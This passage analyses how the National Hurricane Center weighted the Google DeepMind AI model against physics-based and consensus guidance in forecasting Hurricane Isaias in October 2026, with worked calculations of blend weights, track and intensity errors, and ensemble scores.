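Right after NHC published Advisory 6, an Air Force Reserve aircraft released a dropsonde, an instrument that measures wind and pressure as it falls. The dropsonde measured winds strong enough for NHC to upgrade Isaias to a hurricane at 10:30 p.m. CDT, as FOX 35 Orlando's *NHC* (2026) reported that night. The track forecast did not depend on the upgrade.

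### Estimating the weight of GDMI

The positions of the tracks allow a rough estimate of how far NHC had moved toward the DeepMind model. The calculation compares three positions for the same forecast hour:

*w* = (*O* − *P*) / (*G* − *P*)

Here *O* is the official position, *P* is the position in the physics-based models and *G* is GDMI's position, all measured as distances east of a fixed point. The implied weight of GDMI, *w*, is 0 if the official forecast matches the physics-based models and 1 if it matches GDMI.

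Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physics-based models put the storm 20 nautical miles east of a lighthouse, GDMI puts it 120 miles east, and NHC puts it 80 miles east. Then

*w* = (80 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 0.6

and the implied weight is 60%. For advisory 4, the reported order of the tracks from west to east was physics-based models, official forecast, GDMI. That order means only that *w* was somewhere between 0 and 1.

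A more precise figure would need archived positions from the models. Lanza's landfall ranges allow a crude attempt for the night of 7 October, and it shows how fragile the method is. The middle of the tropical models' range, Biloxi to Destin, is at about 87.7°W. The middle of the DeepMind range is at about 86.85°W. With the official track at 87.6°W, the implied weight of GDMI is

(87.7 − 87.6) / (87.7 − 86.85) ≈ 12%

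But many physics-based forecasts were farther west than that. If Biloxi, at 88.9°W, represents them instead, the implied weight is

(88.9 − 87.6) / (88.9 − 86.85) ≈ 63%

Neither number is a serious estimate, because both use the middle of a range of landfalls instead of a model's track. But with the same official forecast, changing *P* changes the answer fivefold. NHC had at least a dozen physics-based tracks, and none was the obvious choice for *P*.

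The formula also works badly when the models are close together, because NHC rounds its published positions to a tenth of a degree. A tenth of a degree of longitude is about 5 nautical miles at this latitude, so rounding can move the official position east or west by up to 2.6 nautical miles. That changes *w* by less than 3 percentage points if GDMI and the physics-based models are 100 nautical miles apart, but by up to 26 if they are 10 nautical miles apart.

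Isaias adds another difficulty, because the models disagreed about speed as well as direction. Imagine that at a particular hour GDMI has the storm 60 nautical miles east and 80 miles north of the physics-based position, while NHC has it 45 miles east and 20 miles north. NHC has gone 75% of the way to GDMI from west to east but only 25% of the way from south to north. The usual way to combine the two is to find the nearest point to the official position on the straight line between the models:

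*w* = (45 × 60 + 20 × 80) / (60² + 80²) = 0.43

In this example, the forecaster accepted most of GDMI's eastward shift but little of its extra speed, which the weight of 43% doesn't show. The official position is also 24 miles from the line between the two forecasts, so no blend of them could have produced it.

Even with perfect data, *w* would not show how the forecaster reasoned, because a forecaster could reach the same position by following another aid or by moving the track in stages. In the lighthouse example, suppose HCCA puts the storm 100 miles east. A forecaster who gives HCCA 75% of the weight and the physics-based models 25% arrives at 80 miles without consulting GDMI, yet the formula gives GDMI a weight of 60%.

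Successive forecasts can help separate these possibilities. A forecaster who is moving the track in stages will normally move it again in the next cycle if the aids stay where they are. The forecasters may have been doing this during the day on 7 October, after Blake left the track short of both GDMI and HCCA. They probably weren't still doing it that night, since the guidance hardly changed between advisories 6 and 7 and Papin left the track almost where it was. By 10 p.m., the official track was apparently about as far east as they wanted it.

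## 8 and 9 October 2026: the forecast holds until landfall

The most explicit account of how NHC used the DeepMind model for Isaias is in discussion 7, published at 4 a.m. CDT on 8 October, about 40 hours before landfall. The forecaster, Papin, mentioned GDMI once for the track and once for the intensity. GDMI was one of the two aids that decided the track forecast, but Papin argued for the intensity forecast mainly from measurements of the storm and its surroundings.

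### The turn north

At 4 a.m. the center was at 23.3°N, 91.2°W, and Isaias was moving east-northeast at 8 knots. Papin called the ridge of high pressure east of the Bahamas the most critical steering feature. He expected the ridge and the trough to the west to turn Isaias northeast and then north over the next 24 to 48 hours. A disturbance from the Rocky Mountains would strengthen the trough, which would capture the storm after landfall. A cutoff low (an upper-level low separated from the main jet stream) would then form over the Tennessee Valley.

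This explains why Isaias would turn, but the physics-based and AI models still disagreed about exactly where. To choose between them on physical grounds, Papin would have needed a reason to think that one group had forecast the ridge or the trough incorrectly, and the discussion doesn't give one.

### Why the track leaned on GDMI and HCCA

Papin kept the track very close to the previous one. He wrote that it "continues to lead [evidently 'lean'] more on" GDMI and HCCA because the two aids had been "our best performing track guidance this year."

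The word "continues" fits EconoTimes' account of advisory 6, so the preference was at least six hours old. "More" implies that the other aids still had some weight in the forecast. Papin didn't say how much weight went to GDMI and how much to HCCA.

Papin had given almost the same justification a year earlier for following the AI models' more westward track for Hurricane Melissa. This reasoning is sensible when forecasters can't tell which models have the steering winds right. GDMI's output doesn't include a physical explanation for its track, so the main evidence for trusting it is the accuracy of its past forecasts.

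The argument's weakness is that a good average doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a particular storm. The 2026 record also probably came mostly from the eastern Pacific. Isaias was the first Atlantic storm of the year with an eye visible on satellite pictures, and the eye only appeared on the afternoon after Papin wrote, so forecasters had seen little of how GDMI handled a strong Atlantic hurricane that season.

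In discussion 7, Papin mentioned only the mean of the DeepMind ensemble. For Melissa, Papin had also counted how many members reached Category 4 or 5, but here Papin did not give such a count or say how far apart the members' landfalls were. Papin may have looked at the individual members and left them out of the text.

The hurricane warning extended about 115 nautical miles east of the point where Papin's track crossed the Alabama coast and only about 65 nautical miles west of it. The eastern AI tracks would justify this, but so would the winds of a northbound hurricane, which are usually strongest on its eastern side. Papin didn't say which mattered more.

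### The intensity forecast

Papin first estimated that Isaias already had surface winds of 70 knots. The dropsonde that led NHC to upgrade it to a hurricane had measured an average wind of 76 knots in the lowest 150 meters, and a NOAA aircraft's Doppler radar then measured winds of up to 80 knots at a height of 500 meters. Winds are usually weaker at the surface, and an experimental method for converting the radar winds to the standard height of 10 meters supported 70 knots.

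The forecast had the winds rising to 85 knots by 1 p.m. on Thursday and 95 knots by 1 a.m. on Friday, then falling to 90 knots by 1 p.m. on Friday, with the center still over the Gulf. The peak of 95 knots was just below the 96-knot minimum for a major hurricane.

Papin placed the first part of this forecast near the upper end of the guidance, close to HCCA and GDMI, and gave several reasons to expect so much strengthening:

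- The storm had intensified despite about 20 knots of wind shear, and Papin didn't expect the shear to increase much for another 24 hours.
- The water was at 30°C and the air was moist enough.
- The storm's circulation still tilted northward with height, but less than it had during the previous day's flight. A more upright storm is better able to strengthen.

But the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, kept appearing and disappearing between aircraft passes, and Papin called the intensity forecast "somewhat tricky."

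Papin expected the shear to rise to 40 or 50 knots in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall and weaken the storm somewhat, but didn't name an aid for this stage. Papin also warned of strong gusts well inland, because the interaction with the trough might spread the winds over a larger area while the peak wind fell, a change that GDMI's single wind speed can't show.

The DeepMind run used for this cycle's GDMI would normally have begun at 7 p.m. CDT on Wednesday, several hours before the upgrade. NHC's interpolation could adjust the run's winds to the new estimate of 70 knots, but it could not account for the storm becoming more upright, so Papin had to consider that separately.

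As with Iselle, a reader can't tell whether the forecaster started from the aids or only noted afterward which ones agreed, but could check the case for 95 knots against the aircraft data and the shear forecast. The forecaster chose between the western and eastern tracks based on the aids' past performance, which is not information about Isaias itself.

### Thursday afternoon: a small move east

Advisory 8 followed at 10 a.m. CDT, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Graphics*. The evidence on how the weighting changed after discussion 7 comes from two of the seven later discussions, numbers 9 and 13, so forecasters may have named GDMI in any of the other five.

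*HURRICANE CENTER* (2026), from the local news site BocaNewsNow, reprinted discussion 9, from 4 p.m. CDT on 8 October. Isaias had turned northeast and was moving at 10 knots. The forecaster "nudged" the forecast track slightly east and wrote that it followed the latest "corrected consensus" guidance, almost certainly HCCA.

Discussion 9's omission of GDMI is weak evidence that NHC had stopped relying on it. HCCA and GDMI may have been so close together that naming one was enough, and HCCA may already have included GDMI. The new track also moved toward the AI models, not back toward the physics-based ones. Still, the wording differs from Papin's, and someone who read only discussion 9 would not learn that the DeepMind model had played any part in the forecast.

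Observations of the storm's strength conflicted that afternoon. A satellite estimate gave 77 knots. Aircraft crews had found no drop in central pressure and no stronger winds at flight level, but their radar measurements just above the surface supported 85 knots, which the forecaster chose. Papin had predicted 85 knots for a time three hours before this, so the first part of the intensity forecast had gone well.

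The forecaster again set the intensity forecast at the high end of the guidance, this time without naming an aid. The main question was when the increasing shear would outweigh the effect of the warm water, including an especially warm eddy near the storm's path. The forecaster thought this would take 12 to 24 hours and predicted more strengthening overnight, followed by some weakening near the coast.

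By then NHC had also extended the storm surge warning east from Steinhatchee to the Suwannee River. The hurricane warning stayed the same.

### Friday: Category 3, then shear

Isaias strengthened more than Papin had predicted. By 7:20 a.m. CDT on 9 October, its winds had reached 120 mph (about 105 knots) and its central pressure had fallen to 959 millibars, from 975 the previous afternoon, according to *Hurricane Isaias Hits Northwest Florida*, a blog that tracked the storm's position and strength. Isaias was now a Category 3 hurricane, about 240 miles south of Pensacola. Papin's forecast for that time works out at roughly 92 knots, about 13 knots too low, even though it had been near the upper end of the guidance.

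In *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*, Lowry (2026) wrote that Isaias strengthened late because it was crossing the warm eddy that morning and the shear had not yet begun to disrupt its core. The new model runs also forecast later weakening, and Google's 1,000-member ensemble now kept Isaias at or near its peak until the last few hours before landfall. Both versions of HAFS showed that it could reach Category 4 before weakening, and one forecast winds of 140 mph early that afternoon.

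Lanza (2026) wrote in *Isaias, now a major hurricane, will approach the western Florida Panhandle tonight* that the track forecast was basically unchanged. Lanza's map of Google DeepMind's forecasts showed landfall between Gulf Shores, Alabama, and Destin, a narrower range than on Wednesday night, when the forecasts had extended as far east as Panama City. Lanza expected the storm to strengthen for another six to eight hours, leaving only the last 100 to 150 miles before landfall for wind shear to weaken it.

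That morning, NHC raised its surge forecast to 6–9 feet between the Alabama state line and Grayton Beach, east of Destin, and lowered it slightly for Mobile Bay and the Alabama coast. Lowry linked the increase to the growing chance of a stronger landfall. The lower figures for Alabama fit a track that now ended in Florida.

By 4 p.m. CDT Isaias's winds had dropped slightly to 115 mph, but it was still a Category 3 hurricane, as WQIK reported in *Hurricane Isaias' Eye Within 100 Miles of Pensacola, Winds Down Slightly* (2026). According to that advisory's discussion, number 13, reprinted in BocaNewsNow's *HURRICANE ISAIAS LIKELY TO BE MAJOR HURRICANE WHEN IT STRIKES NEAR PENSACOLA* (2026), the shear had risen to between 30 and 40 knots, the circulation was tilting again, and the most intense thunderstorms were mainly on the northern side of the eye.

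In the discussion, the forecaster had to reconcile conflicting wind measurements, a judgement that no aid could make. An Air Force Reserve crew had measured 136 knots at 10,000 feet. Forecasters usually take the surface wind to be about 90% of the wind at that height, which would give 122 knots, or Category 4. But dropsondes in the eyewall showed the wind weakening sharply near the sea and suggested only 90 to 95 knots at the surface. Radar from Mobile showed 100 to 110 knots at about 10,000 feet. The forecaster settled on 100 knots and warned that Isaias would probably be gustier than a normal hurricane of that strength, because the faster winds were not far above the ground.

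The forecaster no longer singled out any track aid, writing that the guidance had converged on a landfall near Pensacola that evening. The storm was about 90 miles from the city and moving almost due north, which left little disagreement over its track.

For intensity, the forecaster named HAFS, the older regional hurricane model HWRF and two statistical models, SHIPS and LGEM. These models indicated that Isaias would be at or near major hurricane strength at landfall. The forecaster again did not list GDMI, possibly because it had little to add so close to the coast. The DeepMind model works in six-hour steps, so its forecasts nearest to landfall were for 7 p.m., before the center reached the coast, and 1 a.m., when it would be well inland. GDMI's 12-hour intensity forecasts had also been slightly less accurate than NHC's in 2025.

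### Landfall near Destin

Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. CDT (9:30 p.m. EDT) on 9 October, moving north at 19 mph. NHC put the maximum sustained winds at 105 mph and the central pressure at 971 millibars (Smith, 2026, *Isaiah Makes Landfall Near Destin, Florida with Winds Reaching 105 mph*, which uses the English form of the name). The center was about 40 miles east of Pensacola and 50 miles west-northwest of Panama City. *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall in western Florida Panhandle as Category 2 storm* (Boggs, 2026) gives the time as about 8:35 p.m.

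Some coverage still reflected the afternoon's expectation of a Category 3 landfall. WFTV's *Hurricane Isaias nears Florida Panhandle as a 115 mph Category 3 storm* (2026) had said Isaias would probably strike at that strength between Pensacola and Destin. Reuters' *Category 2 Hurricane Isaias makes landfall near Destin, Florida, NHC says* (2026) first reported a Category 3 landfall and was then corrected.

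A weather station near Santa Rosa Sound recorded a sustained wind of 91 mph and a gust of 116 mph. Pensacola had a gust of 102 mph, and the surge reached five and a half feet near Panama City, according to HOT 105.7's *Hurricane Isaias On Land, Moving North* (2026). By 10 p.m. CDT the maximum winds had fallen to 90 mph. More than 400,000 customers in Florida and 200,000 in Alabama had lost power.

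The landfall wind of 105 mph, or about 90 knots, was close to what Papin had predicted 40 hours earlier. Papin's table had 90 knots for 1 p.m. that day, with the center still offshore and the storm weakening. The match was partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. Isaias peaked about 10 knots above the highest wind in the table, then weakened more before reaching the coast than Papin had expected.

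### How far off the landfall forecast was

NHC doesn't list a landfall point in its forecast table, but the positions in discussion 7 can be used to estimate one. The calculation below is a rough one from published positions, not an official NHC score.

The table has the center at 28.4°N, 87.6°W at 1800 UTC on 9 October and at 31.0°N, 87.6°W at 0600 UTC on 10 October. The forecast storm therefore moves due north by 2.6 degrees of latitude in 12 hours. At 87.6°W the coast is at about 30.25°N, so the fraction of the 12 hours that passes before landfall is

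(30.25 − 28.4) / (31.0 − 28.4) = 1.85 / 2.6 = 0.71

That is about 8.5 hours, which puts the forecast landfall at about 02:30 UTC, or 9:30 p.m. CDT. The real landfall was near 86.5°W at about 01:30 UTC. A degree of longitude is about 51.8 nautical miles wide at that latitude, so the distance along the coast is

(87.6 − 86.5) × 51.8 ≈ 57 nautical miles

The forecast landfall was about 57 nautical miles (66 miles) too far west and an hour late. The distance could be off by several miles because the forecast positions are rounded and the landfall point is approximate.

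A standard track error is different because it compares the two positions at the same moment. At 01:30 UTC, when Isaias reached the coast at about 30.4°N, the forecast center was still offshore at 30.0°N. It was about 57 nautical miles too far west and 22 too far south, which gives

√(57² + 22²) ≈ 61 nautical miles

Isaias was moving north, so almost all of the westward error was cross-track. The 22 miles were along-track, with the forecast storm behind the real one. The forecast storm was moving at 13 knots, while the real one was moving at more than 16 when it came ashore. At 13 knots, a storm takes about 1.7 hours to cover 22 nautical miles, but the forecast landfall was only an hour late. The forecast storm had a shorter distance to travel because the Alabama coast at 87.6°W is farther south than the coast at Destin.

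NHC's verification will not include this number either, because NHC scores forecasts at fixed six-hourly times. For discussion 7, it will compare the 36-hour position with the best track at 1800 UTC on 9 October and the 48-hour position with the best track at 0600 UTC on 10 October. Landfall came between the two, 43.5 hours after the start of the cycle. The average official Atlantic track error in 2025 was 42 nautical miles at 36 hours and 49 at 48 hours, so by this rough comparison the forecast was somewhat less accurate than usual.

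The same method can show when the error developed. Except for the landfall, the reported positions are NHC's operational ones, as the blog recorded them. The forecast positions are interpolated linearly between the points in Papin's table.

| Time (CDT) | Forecast center | Reported center | Track error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct, 7 a.m. | 23.6°N, 90.8°W | 23.7°N, 90.6°W | 13 nmi |
| 8 Oct, 4 p.m. | 24.6°N, 89.7°W | 24.4°N, 89.3°W | 23 nmi |
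| 9 Oct, 7:20 a.m. | 27.2°N, 88.1°W | 27.0°N, 87.6°W | 28 nmi |
| 9 Oct, 8:30 p.m. (landfall) | 30.0°N, 87.6°W | 30.4°N, 86.5°W | 61 nmi |
| 9 Oct, 10 p.m. | 30.4°N, 87.6°W | 30.8°N, 86.5°W | 63 nmi |

Isaias was east of the forecast track from the first morning, but most of the error developed on the last day. Papin had expected the storm to reach 87.6°W at about 28.4°N and then head due north. It reached that longitude more than 80 nautical miles farther south, while still moving north-northeast, and continued to drift east until landfall. The forecast was therefore too far west, toward the physics-based models, even though NHC had leaned toward the eastern aids. In a later analysis, Lowry called the DeepMind forecast a "huge win."

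The error mattered in Pensacola. On Papin's track, the city would have been east of the center, on the side with the higher surge. Isaias instead passed east of the city, leaving it on the side where the winds blow mostly offshore. Destin was outside the most likely landfall area in discussion 7 but well inside the hurricane warning, which NHC had issued there about 46 hours before the center arrived.

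## How the forecasts scored and what forecasters concluded

A week after landfall, Lowry published an analysis of the Isaias forecasts by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina. In that analysis, the DeepMind ensembles were much more accurate than the others for track. Later in October, the National Hurricane Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the DeepMind model had beaten the other models for track but had done worse than NHC's own forecast for intensity. Neither account compares the official track error with GDMI's, so estimates of what NHC gained by relying on GDMI must use less direct evidence.

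### The fair energy score

HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy score. A track error needs only one forecast position, such as the ensemble mean, whereas the energy score takes in the position of every member. In its standard form, for *N* members at positions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a storm whose true position is *y*, the score is

fES = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*‖ − [1 / (2*N*(*N* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

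The double bars stand for the distance between two points. The score is the fair CRPS used in training the DeepMind model, but with distances on a map instead of differences between numbers. Lower scores are better.

Lowry says the score depends on both the track error and how closely the members agree. But agreement alone doesn't produce a good score, as an invented four-member ensemble shows. Distances are in nautical miles.

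| Where the four members are | Average distance from the storm | Spread term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 miles north, south, east and west of the storm | 30.0 | 24.1 | 5.9 |
| The same pattern, centered 100 miles too far west | 102.2 | 24.1 | 78.1 |
| All at one point, 100 miles too far west | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| A pattern with 100-mile arms, centered 100 miles too far west | 120.7 | 80.5 | 40.2 |

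The ensemble whose four members all forecast the same wrong place scores worst. The widely scattered ensemble is centered just as far from the storm but scores much better, because its spread gives users some warning that the forecast is uncertain.

The score is called "fair" because its formula uses *N* − 1 where the plain energy score uses *N*. Using *N* shrinks the spread term, which puts small ensembles at a disadvantage. The correction makes little difference for the ensembles compared here. With a spread term of 60 nautical miles, it improves the score of the 31-member US ensemble by about 2 nautical miles and that of Google's 1,000-member ensemble by less than 0.1 nautical miles.

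### Three groups of ensembles

HurriLab's scores for Isaias fell into three groups:

- All the current versions of the DeepMind model were practically tied for first place, with very low scores at every forecast time.
- ECMWF's AI ensemble and the new AI ensemble based on the GFS came next. The GFS one had only entered service in December 2025, so this was its first hurricane season.
- The physics-based ECMWF and GFS ensembles were a distant third. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

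The DeepMind versions tied, which suggests that a newer version would have made little difference to NHC's track forecast. If HurriLab's comparison included WeatherNext 3, that model's improvements didn't give it a visible lead over the older model behind GDMI.

The gap between the first and third groups also helps locate the error in the physics-based forecasts. The DeepMind model starts from ECMWF's analysis, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble starts from variations on it. Errors in that analysis are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the ensemble took Isaias too far west. The two systems must have predicted the ridge, the trough or the storm itself differently over the following days.

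Wallace Hogsett, HurriLab's chief executive, founded the company in June 2026 after leading the integration of AI models at NHC. He also co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the DeepMind model, so HurriLab's evaluation was not independent. The model had also been trained using a score closely related to the one HurriLab chose, which may have helped it a little. But anyone with the archived tracks can repeat the calculation, and the physics-based ensembles also did badly on plain track error. The ranking is probably right, although the exact scores may change when NHC finishes its best track.

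The ranking covers only track, so the second-place finish of ECMWF's AI ensemble doesn't show that NHC could have used it to predict how strong Isaias would be. A year earlier, ECMWF's AI model had forecast track about as well as the DeepMind model, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple baseline built from past storms, as Lowry wrote for Local 10 in September. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it applied only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that HurriLab scored.

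### The place and time of landfall

HurriLab also compared where and when each ensemble predicted Isaias would make landfall. The DeepMind ensembles came closest to the actual landfall at Destin, and more than three days ahead they predicted the time to within a few hours. The physics-based ECMWF and GFS ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

NHC issued its first advisory about 77 hours before landfall, so the DeepMind model predicted the timing correctly almost as soon as there was a depression. Forecasters had slightly less notice than that, because each run reaches them several hours after its start time.

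NHC's official forecast never had the delay of the physics-based ensembles. From the start, it predicted landfall on Friday or early Saturday, and Isaias came ashore on Friday evening.

If Blake had adopted the slower timing on Wednesday, NHC could have waited until Thursday morning to issue the hurricane watch. People on the coast would then have had about 26 hours' notice of the first tropical-storm-force winds instead of 50. That extra day of notice may be the most useful result of discounting the slow ensembles. It is unclear how much of it came from GDMI, because HCCA and some of the regional hurricane models may also have forecast a faster storm.

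### Brennan's assessment of the intensity forecasts

In Meszaros's paraphrase, Brennan said the DeepMind model "still needs some work" on intensity. He also said NHC's team regularly gives Google feedback on it. The article gives no figures for the track or intensity comparison and doesn't say whether the model predicted that Isaias would be stronger or weaker than it was.

A rough comparison with NHC's operational estimates shows that the official wind forecast in discussion 7, from early on 8 October, was about 3 knots too high for Thursday afternoon and 10 to 15 knots too low for early Friday afternoon. The highest wind it forecast, 95 knots, was about 10 knots below the actual peak. The average official error for Atlantic storms in 2025 was 9 knots at 24 hours and 12 knots at 36 hours, so this was an ordinary intensity forecast. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), published on 24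 November, gives the same peak as the operational estimate, 120 mph.

Papin wrote that the strengthening phase of the official forecast in that cycle was close to the HCCA and GDMI intensity aids, so GDMI probably missed the peak by a similar amount. The difference Brennan described must have been fairly small, or have come from other cycles or from the weakening before landfall.

Brennan compared the DeepMind model with NHC's blended forecast. A photo caption in the same article says the model beat the physics-based models on the path but "didn't do as well" on strength, which could mean that those models predicted strength better. The forecasts from 7 October suggest that they didn't, because most of the hurricane models Lanza looked at predicted a weaker peak than the DeepMind ensemble did, and Isaias went on to reach Category 3.

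### What leaning east gained

NHC will probably publish official scores for Isaias in spring 2027, in its report on the 2026 season. Until then, the landfall ranges from the evening of 7 October allow a rough comparison of the forecast aids with the official track a few hours later.

The official track in discussion 7 crossed the coast about 57 nautical miles west of the actual landfall. The middle of Lanza's range for the DeepMind model was about 18 miles west of it, and Biloxi, at the western end of the range for the hurricane models, was about 124 miles west. If Biloxi represents the western physics-based tracks, moving the forecast toward the eastern aids reduced the landfall error by 67 miles, and matching the DeepMind model would have reduced it by another 39.

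The official forecast was only 5 miles better than the middle of the hurricane models' range, which was 62 nautical miles west of the landfall. The ECMWF and GFS ensembles were farther west than the hurricane models as a group, and NHC could have followed any of them. Leaning east therefore improved the forecast by somewhere between almost nothing and about 70 miles, depending on what NHC would have forecast otherwise.

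HCCA is harder to rank because, without its archived positions, nobody can say whether it beat GDMI. Its track was east of the official one on the morning of 7 October, according to EconoTimes, and the official track followed it on the afternoon of 8 October. Isaias came ashore east of both official tracks, so HCCA was probably better than the official forecast on at least the morning of 7 October.

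### How much one storm can show

Before Isaias made landfall, NHC made ten track forecasts that it could check at 24 hours, six at 48 hours and two at 72 hours. Under the rule that forecasts less than 18 hours apart are not independent, these count as four independent tests at 24 hours, two at 48 and one at 72. The storm formed less than four days before landfall, so it provides no test of four-day or five-day landfall forecasts, where GDMI's lead over NHC had been largest earlier in 2026.

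The models' errors were also related. If the physics-based ensembles all misjudged the same trough, that counts more like one mistake than many separate ones.

Preliminary season-long figures by James Franklin, which Lowry reported a week after landfall, showed that the DeepMind model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones across all storms in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. If Franklin had already included Isaias, the storm did not reverse the ranking from early September.

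NOAA counted ten named Atlantic storms in 2026, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The DeepMind model's 2026 record on strong Atlantic hurricanes therefore consists of this one storm, and Brennan preferred NHC's forecast of its intensity.

### Relying on a model that nobody can fully explain

Lowry gave the DeepMind model the highest praise, telling Meszaros that it was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen." Two seasons of track scores support a claim close to that, but the intensity scores don't, because GDMI only about matched NHC in 2025 and was behind HCCA by September 2026. HCCA combines models, so Lowry could accept that result and still call DeepMind's the best single model.

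Brian McNoldy, the University of Miami researcher, also found the model's quick rise impressive, because new models usually take years to refine. But he said depending on the model "makes us a little uncomfortable, because we like to know *why*" it gets the right answer. Lowry shared part of this concern and pointed out that nobody knows why the model gets a forecast wrong, either.

A forecaster can judge a model by its record without understanding it, as Papin did on 8 October. But a forecaster can't tell from the record whether today's storm resembles the earlier ones, and an explanation of the model would help most with that. If forecasters had known that the DeepMind model was good at predicting ridges like the one east of the Bahamas, they would have had a reason to trust it for Isaias in particular.

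Forecasters can also inspect more of the model's forecast than the phrase "black box" suggests. The DeepMind model predicts the whole atmosphere in six-hour steps, although Lowry told Meszaros that AI models have little information about the atmosphere beyond the current picture. A forecaster can see from its maps how far west it builds the ridge, how deep it makes the trough and whether the predicted track follows from the predicted winds. The forecaster can then compare its ridge with the one in the ECMWF model and check both against new observations, though the maps don't explain why the network put the ridge where it did.

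This kind of check is harder for intensity. The model gives the maximum wind on a separate output map, and the winds on its 28 km grid are too weak to confirm it. For Isaias, Papin based his case for rapid strengthening mainly on measurements of the storm. McNoldy's objection is therefore stronger for intensity, where the model also has a weaker record.

Because AI models change quickly, their past scores are a less reliable guide to future performance. Lowry said that AI models receive updates within months or even weeks, while traditional models get them once a year at best, and that a year of AI progress in hurricane prediction would once have taken a decade or more. If Google replaces the model behind GDMI, forecasters can't assume that the new version is as reliable as the old one. They can test it on past storms first, as NHC did in 2025, but such tests don't cover everything that can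 go wrong in live use.

### Brennan's case for blending

Brennan defended NHC's use of a "blend of the best models" by arguing that every storm poses different problems. Brennan also argued that progress never comes from just one thing. NHC's intensity errors are about half what they were when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, which Brennan credited to better models and better data from satellites and aircraft. Most of that improvement came before the DeepMind model existed.

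The statistical case for a blend depends on how different the aids' errors are. Suppose the better of two unbiased aids has a typical error of *s*₁, the other has *s*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. Giving the weaker aid some weight reduces the error as long as

*r* < *s*₁ / *s*₂

An even blend has to meet a stricter condition to beat the better aid:

*r* < (3*s*₁² − *s*₂²) / (2*s*₁*s*₂)

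In the Atlantic in 2025, the average track error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles for GDMI and 87.4 for HCCA. With those averages in place of *s*₁ and *s*₂, giving HCCA some weight reduces the error when the correlation is below 0.76, but an even blend beats GDMI only when the correlation is below about 0.48. At a correlation of 0.6, the best blend would give GDMI 82% of the weight and have an error only 2% smaller than GDMI's. At 0.3, it would give GDMI 69% of the weight and have an error 10% smaller than GDMI's.

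For track, these figures favor a blend that relies heavily on GDMI over one that weights all the aids equally. HCCA's errors also became more like GDMI's after NHC added GDMI to HCCA's inputs, so there is less to gain from combining the two.

### Would following GDMI outright have been better?

NHC's track forecast for Isaias would probably have been more accurate if it had followed GDMI. On 7 October, GDMI's track lay east of the official forecast, and the storm came ashore farther east than NHC predicted. The DeepMind ensembles had the best landfall position. Forecasters could have chosen GDMI without hindsight, since it had the best track record before the storm formed.

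A smaller track error would not necessarily have meant better warnings. Destin was already under a hurricane warning by Wednesday night, and that day's surge forecast of 5 to 7 feet included it. A forecast based on GDMI alone might have led to warnings for less of the coast to the west and shown sooner that the center would pass east of Pensacola. But Pensacola still had a gust of 102 mph, so a forecast that encouraged people there to relax would have had risks as well as benefits.

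Following GDMI in every storm would also have meant following its sudden shifts, like those for Melissa and Lowell. Brennan called continuity one of the main things human forecasters provide, and Lowry explained in Local 10 that they want to see whether a shift is a real trend before they make a big change. The drawback is that the official track lags when the shift is real. Suppose, hypothetically, that NHC moves its track halfway to GDMI in each forecast. If GDMI shifts 60 nautical miles east and stays there, the official track is 30 miles behind it in the first forecast, 15 in the second and about 8 in the third. If GDMI instead shifts back after six hours, the official track never moves more than 30 miles from its original position, and fewer people change their plans unnecessarily.

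Waiting therefore does little harm when landfall is two or three days away, but much more when it is close. For Isaias, the models had disagreed since the first day, and by Wednesday night the guidance was hardly changing from one cycle to the next. NHC could probably have moved its track closer to GDMI's then without much risk of having to move it back.

If Brennan's comparison is right, following GDMI outright for intensity would have been a mistake. A forecaster could take the track from GDMI and the winds from HCCA, the best intensity aid of the year, but the two forecasts might have the storm reaching land at different times. If landfall came six hours earlier in HCCA's forecast, its winds would already be falling while GDMI's track still had the center over warm water. The forecaster has to reconcile the two and then work out which places need a warning. Brennan described this last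 step as translating the forecast "into the hazard space," and said it was the part the public should pay attention to.
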